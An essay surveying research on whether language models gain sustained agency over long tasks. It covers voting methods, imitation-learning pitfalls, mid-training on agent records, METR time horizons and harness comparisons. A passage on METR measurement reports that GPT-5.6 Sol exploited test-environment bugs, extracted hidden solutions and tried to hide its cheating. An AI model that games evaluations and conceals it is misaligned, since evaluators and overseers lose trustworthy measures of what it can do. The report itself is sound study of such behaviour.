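A Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that is 99 per cent accurate per move has practically no chance of getting them all right without voting. If a move must lead by four votes before it is accepted, the chance of a wrong move falls to about 1 in 96 million, and the model solves the whole puzzle 99 per cent of the time.

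But voting makes errors more likely when the model is usually wrong. If q is 0.4, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time when the winner must lead by three votes, and less than 2 per cent when it must lead by ten. A single step like this can make the whole task fail, however well the model handles the rest.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles. A row has n red pieces on the left, n blue pieces on the right and one empty space between them, and the player swaps the two groups by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy, and the models couldn't use tools. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, it was wrong at most 8 per cent of the time on any move.

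In most of these errors, the model chose the right move but wrote down the new row incorrectly, often leaving out one piece from a long run of the same colour. Different models had trouble with different moves, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining several models might help.

Their own method, LEAD, also samples each move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts the move. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then decides the disputed move by a vote among the rest. A model may get a difficult move right as part of a longer sequence even if it usually fails on that move alone.

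| Model and puzzle size | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, n = 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, n = 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, n = 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, n = 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

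With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour but solved almost all of those with 16. Accumulating random errors can't explain this, because they would make the longer puzzle harder. The puzzle with 15 has a move that the model usually gets wrong, while the one with 16 apparently does not.

With LEAD, o4-mini wrote about 7 million tokens for the 195 moves of the puzzle with 13 pieces of each colour, compared with 1.5 million with voting and 460,000 with one answer per move. LEAD can also miss a hard step if all the initial answers make the same mistake. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on the largest puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 answers for each move to get one that differed.

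Earlier steps in the same context can also help. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it usually got the rest right too. Removing the history therefore removes both old errors that could mislead the model and correct work that could guide it. MAKER and LEAD also depend on a person to divide the task into steps and decide what information each model call needs. The position of the disks is enough for the Tower of Hanoi, but choosing what to carry over from Monday to Thursday is a large part of a week's bookkeeping.

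## Can a model learn to act from other people's text?

The bookkeeper moving the shop's accounts makes dozens of small decisions about what to check, what to note down and what to leave until later. Hardly any of them reach the internet. If she publishes a guide afterwards, she will list the categories that worked and leave out the two sets she tried first. Most published writing, including proofs and recipes, gives the result more often than the failed attempts behind it, and few people have reason to record a week-long project action by action. A model trained on such text therefore gets many examples of finished work but few of the steps somebody took to produce it.

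Software should be an exception, because programmers' tools save every change. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) explain in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* why these records help a base model less than one might expect. Model developers usually pretrain on stretches of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but a whole code repository or the history of its changes can run to hundreds of thousands. Pretraining collections have also tended to present code as separate files and usually contain almost no records of agents at work. So some of the missing experience exists in writing, but training cuts it into pieces too short to show how an early decision affected a later one.

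### The door code

A complete record of people's actions may still leave out what they knew. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this omission can mislead a model that imitates those people.

Suppose a door has a new code every day, always one of the same ten, and the training data show residents typing a code and the door opening. The residents know the day's code, but it appears in the data only when they type it. A model that only watches can't tell which code a resident will type, but once she has typed 4821, it can correctly infer that 4821 is today's code and that the door will open.

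Now the model has to open the door itself. All ten codes were equally common in the data, so it picks one at random and types 4821. If it treats its own typing the way it treated the resident's, it infers that 4821 is right and predicts with certainty that the door will open, although the true chance is one in ten. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their own example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which.

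The mistake is about causes. Today's code determines what a resident types, so her typing is evidence about the code. Nothing connects the code to the model's guess. The repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which statisticians write with the word "do":

P(door opens | a resident typed 4821) = 1

P(door opens | do(type 4821)) = 1/10

For the second line, the model still assigns all ten codes equal probability after typing and changes its estimate only in response to what the door does.

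Without the repair, the model can even become more confident in a code after that code fails. Suppose residents mistype the code one time in a hundred, each wrong code is equally likely, and the lock jams half the time even when the code is right. The model types 4821 and the door stays shut, so the model types 4821 again.

| Failed attempts with 4821 | Probability that 4821 is right, if typing it counts as evidence | Probability if only the door's response counts |
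|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 98% | 5.3% |
| 2 | more than 99.99% | 2.7% |

In the first calculation, a repeated code looks like overwhelming evidence that it is right, because a resident would almost never mistype the same wrong code twice. In the second, the model soon has good reason to try another code. Sinha and colleagues suspected that models treat their own past replies as evidence of what comes next, and the first calculation shows one way that could keep an agent stuck.

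Ortega and colleagues also work out how such a model should choose its next action. It should pick a code at random, weighting each code by its current probability, then do what a resident would do if that code were right. Under broad conditions, this policy eventually matches the expert's.

To apply the repair, the model has to know what causes what. Typing a code into a safe makes it the right code when someone is setting a new one, but not when someone is trying to open the safe, and the record of keystrokes may look the same in both cases. The problem also disappears if the model can see what the expert saw, for example if the data include a note beside the keypad with the code on it. How much the problem affects language models therefore depends on how much of what authors knew appears in their text, which Ortega and colleagues did not measure. Where that knowledge is missing, Foster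 and colleagues' reassuring theorem about copying experts doesn't apply, because a learner who can't see the code can't reproduce the expert's behaviour.

### Imitating a player who is about to make a mistake

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe how the same delusion could arise in text. A model that cannot determine who wrote a research paper predicts "Maxwell", then continues as if an informed author had written that name. They identify a second problem that arises even when the model has all the relevant information.

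Their example is a game in which a player lays down three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever follows. Every other sequence loses.

Suppose the training games come from players who choose at random. Those who open with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they rarely play two more, while those who open with a heart win half the time. Two-thirds of the winning games therefore open with a heart, and a model asked to play like a winner will open with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it opened with a diamond, it would always finish correctly, because every winner who opened that way did. The model tends to avoid a good plan because the players it learned from usually failed to complete it. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

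A larger model or more games from the same players wouldn't help, because the predictions are already exact. Training on the model's own winning games does help. The model wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart, so diamond openings are more common among its wins than among all its games. Each round of training on its wins therefore makes it open with a diamond more often, from a third of the time at first to half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that this process eventually leads to an optimal policy, provided the model starts with some chance of trying every action.

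They tested the idea on noughts and crosses. They trained a network with 2.7 million parameters to predict every possible game, then set it to play like a winner against random opponents. With a draw counted as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first, and 0.83 after two rounds of training on its own games. But its measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, so the result doesn't confirm that the theory explains the improvement.

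Another experiment, similar to the door code, uses a padlock with 15 switches. Ten have the same correct setting in every game, and the other five change from game to game. The experts in the training data knew all 15 settings. After the model trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, a measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened barely rose, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because practice can't reveal settings that change every time. A model that learned from random play, without any expert games, opened 0.05 per cent. So the model learned most of what it could do from imitation, and practice corrected its estimate of whether it had succeeded.

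These are toy games, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-size language models to later work. But their results fit developers' use of RL, which also trains a model on the consequences of its own actions. Ortega and colleagues' method needs an expert who has the hidden information, whereas training a model on its own actions needs only a way to tell success from failure.

### Ruthenis's argument and the replies

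In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis argued in *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that agency had not emerged from pretraining and that existing methods would not produce it. He uses "agency" to mean staying on target even when a task becomes too complex to describe with familiar patterns. He thought language models were as bad at this as they had been in the GPT-3.5 era. In his view, they had learned more patterns, which made them useful for somewhat longer tasks, but coding agents still failed once the code became complex enough.

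His main evidence was AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that gave a language model a goal and ran it in a loop. He argued that if models had even a little autonomy, this simple program would have brought it out. In the comments on the post, he compared agency with reasoning. Asking a model to think step by step had improved its answers almost immediately, but nobody had found a phrase that did the same for pursuing a goal.

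Ruthenis expected RL to turn models into tools that work reliably in particular environments and fail outside them. Each reasoning model seemed to have a fixed limit on how long it could reason productively, and extending that limit took another, larger round of training. He had once thought these models would learn a compact method that worked at any length. He predicted that agents would have similar limits, and that extending them would become steeply more expensive. He was about 80 per cent confident in this overall picture, but added that if AI solved mathematics, his other predictions might fail too.

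One commenter replied that failing to elicit an ability with a prompt is poor evidence that the model lacks it. Prompts had never produced the long, self-correcting reasoning of newer models either. RL did, and researchers later found that fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples could too. Models might likewise have a latent capacity for agency that further training could bring out.

Compounding errors also weaken the AutoGPT argument. A model that chose the right action 90 per cent of the time, and never repaired a mistake, would complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, so it would seem to its users to have no agency. Ruthenis could answer that noticing and repairing mistakes is what he means by agency. The agents that Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained are evidence against him on that point, because RL improved their recovery from planted mistakes more than their ordinary choices. But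 four benchmarks can't show whether this skill carries over to unfamiliar work.

Another commenter thought that RL in many environments should produce a general skill at long tasks. Ruthenis confirmed that they differed on this point. He expected some transfer between environments, but not enough to remove the fixed horizon.

A third compared a language model to a genius with amnesia so severe that they can't stay on task and would be nearly useless, and argued that developers can add the missing memory and control with software around the model. Someone objected that there is no large collection of examples of such a system pursuing goals, and that learning from week-long tasks means waiting a week for each result.

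Others doubted that length was the real obstacle. One commenter imagined replacing a worker halfway through a job with a capable stranger who has little time to read the notes. If the stranger could continue smoothly, future models could probably do the job however long it lasted. They would struggle if the job required weeks of familiarity with one organisation's own way of doing things. The bookkeeper's job is probably a mixture, since anyone can look up how the software works, but learning why the owner records deliveries twice takes time in the shop.

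### Adding records of action

If missing data are the problem, adding records of action should help, even if the training objective stays the same. These records can be added during mid-training, the late stage of next-token training on selected text. *WebChain* (2026), for example, collected human-annotated records of people using real websites and found that the choice of mid-training had a large effect on how much reinforcement learning could later achieve.

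Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA train programming agents on stretches of 256,000 tokens, long enough for almost every document in their training data. About 41 per cent of the data is changes that programmers submitted to public projects, with the surrounding code and often the discussion. Whole repositories, with related files placed together, make up 20 per cent, and another 20 per cent repeats pretraining text so that the model keeps its general abilities. Records of agents at work make up 10 per cent, drawn from more than a million attempts at tasks and containing 30 million tool calls. The rest is mostly edit histories, system logs and other long documents.

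To find out which part mattered, the team mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, with and without the agent records. They then fine-tuned each version on the same examples of agents' work. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether it can complete tasks on a computer's command line.

| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
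|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| Without agent records | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| With agent records | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

The programmers' own records helped only slightly on SWE-bench, and the Terminal-Bench score fell without agent records, though that benchmark is noisy. Most of the improvement came from the 10% of the mixture that showed agents acting. This supports the data argument, but other people's text supplied little of what was missing, and the useful records came largely from other models, which had already learned to act.

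Such records also largely avoid the door code problem. A programmer may know something from a conversation in the corridor, but an agent's record contains its instructions and the replies from its tools, so the new model has access to almost everything the agent saw. The record does not show what the older model learned in its own training. Singhal and colleagues train the new model to predict the agent's actions but not the tools' replies, because training on the replies as well gave worse results.

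More mid-training brought further gains. With 500 billion tokens, the same model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 55.8 to 62.8 per cent. It also solved more problems when it had several attempts at each, so the gain wasn't only in reliability. A 120-billion-parameter model improved from 11.7 to 15.7 per cent on DeepSWE, a harder set of long tasks, after 280 billion tokens. Both models improved with every harness (the program that connects a model to its tools) the team tried. This is only mild evidence against Ruthenis's expectation that agents would fail outside their training environments, because the agent records already covered more than ten harnesses and a new harness is a much smaller change than a new profession.

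None of this measures how much agency a model has before post-training. Singhal and colleagues consider agent benchmarks unreliable for base models, which may fail simply because they continue the document in some other way. They tried simpler tests, such as reconstructing a file after a long series of edits, but the scores didn't reliably predict how well the model would do after post-training. So they compare models only after identical fine-tuning.

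### Do short tasks teach long ones?

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), Men, Jin and colleagues trained a model from scratch so they would know what it had read. They used an artificial world in which items combine to make other items. The model starts with a set of items, some of them useless, and has to make a target item one step at a time. The prompt doesn't include the recipes, so the model has to learn them from training examples. The test uses new combinations of familiar items.

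The team varied the number of examples of long tasks in the training data. The table shows how often the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts.

| Training examples | 1–5 steps | 6–8 steps | 9 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the short ones | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All the short ones, 5% of the middle ones | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All the short and middle ones, 5% of the long ones | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
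| All the short and middle ones, 50% of the long ones | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

A model trained only on short tasks could do the individual steps but almost never combined six of them. Adding a few longer examples helped a lot, but success still dropped sharply on tasks longer than those in the training data. Ruthenis expected something similar of agents, although he was writing about RL and this model learned by imitation.

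Adding long training examples raised success on the longest tasks by about 9 points, from 2.7 per cent for a model trained on all the short and middle-length examples to 11.5 per cent. Men and colleagues compare the 11.5 per cent with the score of zero after training on short tasks alone, which makes the gain look larger. Average success on middle-length tasks fell from 88 to 42 per cent when the long examples were added. There is no obvious reason why they would cause this fall, so individual figures from this experiment may depend a good deal on chance.

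The form of the examples mattered too. When the model learned to write out what each action would produce before acting, its average success was higher than when it learned only the actions, by 45.8 percentage points on long tasks and 9.4 points on short ones. Published text tends to leave out this kind of working, along with the failed attempts.

Recording more failures doesn't necessarily help, however. In another experiment, Men and colleagues mixed four ways of writing good solutions with eight ways of writing poor ones. The resulting model could do some short tasks but almost none of the longer ones. They attribute this to accumulating errors, although the poor examples also tended to skip the planning, which could be part of the cause. A model that imitates examples also learns their mistakes. A record of a failed approach is useful if it shows someone noticing the problem and changing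 course, which is why Singhal and colleagues include recoveries from failure but remove unfinished attempts and records of agents repeatedly inspecting the same files.

Even good long examples can be hard to learn from. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that training on every long continuation doesn't consistently make agents more reliable. Its method first trains the model on the early part of each task, then adds the continuation only where the partly trained model already gives it a high average probability, assuming that these are the continuations the model can learn.

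### Practice and its limits

RL lets a model learn from its own mistakes instead of other people's, but the model must sometimes succeed for this to work. With eight attempts at each task, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have a success to learn from on fewer than 1 per cent of tasks, compared with 57 per cent for a model that succeeds once in ten. A modest amount of mid-training could therefore determine whether RL works at all.

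*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reasoning study called OctoThinker, in which the same RL recipe greatly improved Qwen models but failed on Llama models. The guide attributes the difference to mid-training, which had taught Qwen to check its work and backtrack, so RL had those habits to strengthen. This suggests that when RL fails, the reason may be the starting model more than RL itself, though it doesn't settle whether RL can create reasoning.

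Men and colleagues found the same dependence in their artificial world. Further training was unnecessary, effective, or unable to help, depending on the length of the tasks and the quality of the earlier training data. Standard RL, which rewards only the outcome, was effective over a narrower range of these conditions than on-policy distillation, in which the model acts and a stronger model grades each token it writes. On-policy distillation is much like the usual remedy for behaviour cloning, with another model in place of the human expert.

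This kind of training worked for general habits of planning, but it worked badly when the teacher relied on recipes that the student had never learned. The student could then lose some of its existing knowledge without properly learning the new recipes. Men and colleagues think the training's small weight changes are enough to disturb old facts but not to replace them.

Developers now combine these stages. The largest models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, go through four stages of mid-training, then post-training that concentrates on long tasks. According to the report, extensive training on long tasks makes small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so the developers added a short final stage that uses examples of the models' own loops to discourage looping. Imitation alone would have trouble correcting this, because human authors seldom get stuck in such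 loops and so leave few examples of how to get out.

### Rewards during pretraining

If a model learns to act only from the results of its own actions, waiting until the end of training to provide those results may seem wasteful. On this view, pretraining should use rewards, so that the model learns from the start which continuations achieve something as well as which are common.

One way to do this is to label the training text. Korbak and colleagues pretrained language models on text with scores for how well it matched human preferences, so users could ask for text that scored well. This can take little extra work because the text already exists. But labels aren't enough for agency, as the door code and the card game show. In both cases, the model would still draw the wrong conclusion from its own actions even if every record were perfectly labeled for success. Ortega and colleagues make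 the same point about models that plan by assuming they will reach a goal.

The other way is to let the model act during pretraining and reward the results. This would address both problems, but it would be very inefficient. A text of 8,000 tokens gives the model nearly 8,000 predictions to learn from at once, whereas a week of bookkeeping might produce a single reward. A new model, like the padlock player that started from random play, would also have almost no successes to reward.

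The case for RL is stronger once a model has learned language and basic facts. Heavy imitation late in training seems to reduce what models later gain from RL. Singhal and colleagues cite several studies in which very long fine-tuning had this effect, so they keep agent records to 10 to 15 per cent of their mixture. To find out when RL should begin, researchers could give several models the same total computation, start RL at a different point in each, and test them all on long tasks of a kind that none had practised.

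## Has sustained agency improved as models have scaled?

Agents can finish far longer jobs than they could in 2023. METR, whose records Ord and Zhao analysed, measures a job's length by how long it takes skilled people, and calls the length an agent can finish its time horizon. But METR tests finished products, and developers change the pretraining, the post-training and the surrounding software from one product to the next. We can therefore tell from the horizons that agents have improved, but not whether scale was the reason.

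### From human working time to a time horizon

METR first pays people to do the tasks. In the original study, they had up to eight hours and could earn extra for speed or success, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re. METR took a task's length to be the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Agents then try the same tasks with no time limit and a generous token limit. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent runs.

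For each model, METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, a method set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One way to write the curve is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and a larger β makes success fall more steeply as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that are a quarter as long as h, and 20 per cent of tasks that are four times as long as h.

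The formula assumes that a task gets harder for the model by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models rose steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

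The human times are also uncertain, because METR averages only the successful attempts and has to estimate the length of tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor does not affect their growth rate. It remains untested whether more skilled people did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the growth rate could be wrong too.

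### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the figures below for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives the figure for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the next three figures as they stood in METR's data file in October 2026. The last figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

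| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled nearly six times in 29 months, or about once every five months. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the range where Fithian found that longer tasks were barely harder than shorter ones, so that increase probably overstates how much the models improved. The later increases don't have this problem.

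The exact values depend on METR's tasks and statistical methods as well as on the models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Two months later, METR corrected a mistake in how it applied regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the correction, which lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. The 214-minute estimate for GPT-5 predates the correction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite to 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, then fell to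 about 4.9 hours after the correction.

These choices matter more now because the best models fail too few long tasks to estimate the curve precisely, which also made Astra's no-CoT horizon so uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, so METR considers measurements in that range unstable. None of those measurements can show how an agent would manage a 40-hour week of bookkeeping. Even for Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

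Cheating also made GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon hard to measure. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. Its estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the attempts that involved cheating, and METR doesn't consider any of these values reliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of its analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

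### Succeeding half the time or four times in five

A shop owner who hands over the books would want a model that succeeds more than half the time. Opus 4.5 set a record in late 2025 with a horizon of nearly five hours at 50 per cent success, but its horizon at 80 per cent success was only 27 minutes on METR's older suite. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that the 80 per cent horizon was about the same as for earlier models.

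The same thing happened with Opus 4.6. The two horizons that Metavert lists for each model fix its curve, so they also imply a success rate for tasks of any length:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied success on 1-hour tasks | Implied success on 12-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 81% | 36% |
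| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 81% | 50% |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the estimated 50 per cent horizon doubled, but the success rate on one-hour tasks didn't change. All of the estimated improvement was on long tasks. The intervals are wide, and Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon could be anything from 27 minutes to nearly three hours, but there is no evidence in the estimates that reliability on ordinary tasks improved as fast as the 50 per cent horizon.

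Ord's half-life model would put the 80 per cent horizon at about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Its success rate falls so gradually as tasks get longer that length is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed. It completes some tasks that take a person all day and fails others that take half an hour, presumably for reasons unrelated to length. Reliability has since improved. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the 80 per cent horizon of Mythos Preview from METR's chart as about four hours.

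### What drove the rise?

METR's original study found that horizons doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates are nearer four. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before.

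The two measures agree well. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fifteen points a year would give three doublings, or one every four months. The earlier rate of about eight points a year would give one every seven or eight months. But the rule comes from the same models that METR tested, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

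Epoch notes that the improvement, which it dates to April 2024, roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' greater use of RL. If RL was the cause, the improvement would be evidence that post-training supplied something pretraining had left out. But the timing is a loose match, since o1 came out some months later. Developers were also changing their networks, training text and agent software in those years.

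Outsiders can't separate these causes, because each point in METR's series is a finished model, and OpenAI hasn't published how much of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from pretraining and how much from RL. Even complete records might not settle it, because the effects can multiply. If an old model has a one-hour horizon, better pretraining or better post-training alone might raise it to two hours, while both together raise it to four. The combined gain is three hours, one more than the sum of the separate gains, and that extra hour can't be assigned to either change alone. An interaction like this is likely in practice, since RL can only strengthen behaviour that the starting model sometimes produces. To measure each effect, a developer would have to give the same post-training to base models of several sizes, give different amounts of RL to one base model, and run all the resulting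 models in the same software.

METR, an outside team given access to Anthropic, came closer to an answer but could publish only some of what it found. It spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to the help researchers got from AI.

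This doesn't rule out scale as the cause of the underlying improvement. Compute may have kept growing at its old rate and producing progress at the old rate. The term "training compute" doesn't distinguish pretraining from RL, and AI assistance could have improved either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration.

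### The same model in different software

The harness around a model is easier to study, because researchers can change it without retraining anything. Among other things, it decides what the model remembers and when it stops. WeaveBench is a set of 114 computer tasks that need both a graphical interface and a command line. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, reproduce its official results for two models in four harnesses:

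| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the rival's, so which model looks better at long tasks depends on the harness. Some of the improvement in agents since 2023 could therefore have come from better harnesses, or from training models to work well in a particular one.

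Ma and colleagues then built their own harness, which splits the work among three roles. A manager keeps a record of what the task requires and what is finished, and chooses the next piece of work. An executor does only that piece, starting with a fresh context. An auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager marks something as done only if the auditor confirms it. The harness then discards the executor's history. All three roles normally use the same model.

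With this harness, Qwen 3.7-Plus went from 51.8 to 80.7 per cent on WeaveBench, from 69.7 to 77.2 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, and from 2.8 to 8.3 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks. On a small part of OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0 to 34.3 per cent. The extra roles require more model calls, and some of the gain may come from that additional computation. But Qwen's weights didn't change, so on many tasks it had failed, the model could evidently do every part of the work and only needed external software to keep track of the parts and check them. Such software helps much less with a step the model can't do at all.

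Researchers do not yet know how much long-task ability comes from the model and how much from its harness. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) list this question among the field's most important open problems. They also warn against treating a long context as a solution in itself. A model that can read a million tokens may still start each session with no information from the last one, and a harness that summarises well can keep a long task going with a short context.

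### Where long tasks still fail

Comparisons between short and long tasks often mix up length with difficulty, as Zhao showed with METR's data. HORIZON avoids much of this problem by making the same kind of task longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define a task's length as the smallest number of actions needed to complete it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under 200 dollars has a length of eight, regardless of how many actions an agent takes. The researchers lengthen a task either by adding required steps, such as further permission checks, or by joining several tasks into one.

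The team collected more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success fell as the tasks grew longer, but the length at which it collapsed varied widely. A robot agent could reliably move one coloured cube but failed completely when the task needed three steps in a row, while web agents could handle that many.

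A language model then sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. Errors in planning and memory made up a growing share as tasks got longer. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer had finished. Memory errors include losing track of a condition from the initial instructions. The team checked the sorting on 40 attempts. Agreement was 0.61 between two people and 0.84 between the model and people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Since people often disagreed about why an attempt had failed, the exact shares are less reliable than the general trend.

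The HORIZON team concludes that larger base models alone won't be enough. That doesn't follow from the mix of failures, because a larger model might make fewer errors of every type. Testing the claim would require comparing models that differ only in size. The models tested in HORIZON are also more than a year behind the current frontier.

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on LongAct, a set of 300 simulated household jobs, such as preparing a desk for study, that take a person more than 500 steps. Working in a harness built for these jobs, GPT-5 left 59 per cent of the relevant objects in the right state, compared with 93 per cent for people. It completed only 16 per cent of the jobs in full, so an agent that does most of a long job may still usually leave part of it for its owner to finish.

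Here too the harness mattered more than the size of the model. With a plain set-up, the larger of two models met 6.1 per cent of the conditions and the smaller one met 0.74 per cent. With the specialised harness, the larger model met 51 per cent and the smaller one met 25 per cent, about four times what the larger model achieved with the plain set-up.

*ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, in a survival game of the same name. Each model controlled a character in one shared world for seven hours. The characters had to eat and rest, and could farm, make tools, build a house and explore dungeons. The models could give commands one at a time or write programs that kept running between model calls.

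Most models handled the basics. Eleven kept their characters fed and rested at least 85 per cent of the time, and ten learned to sow, harvest and cook. Only five finished all 37 pieces of a house, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat any of the game's eight regional bosses. Taking more actions didn't bring more progress. Gemini 4 Argon finished a house with 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 13,117 and built one piece. The better models wrote programs to handle repetitive work, while the weaker ones mostly moved about and gathered things one command at a time.

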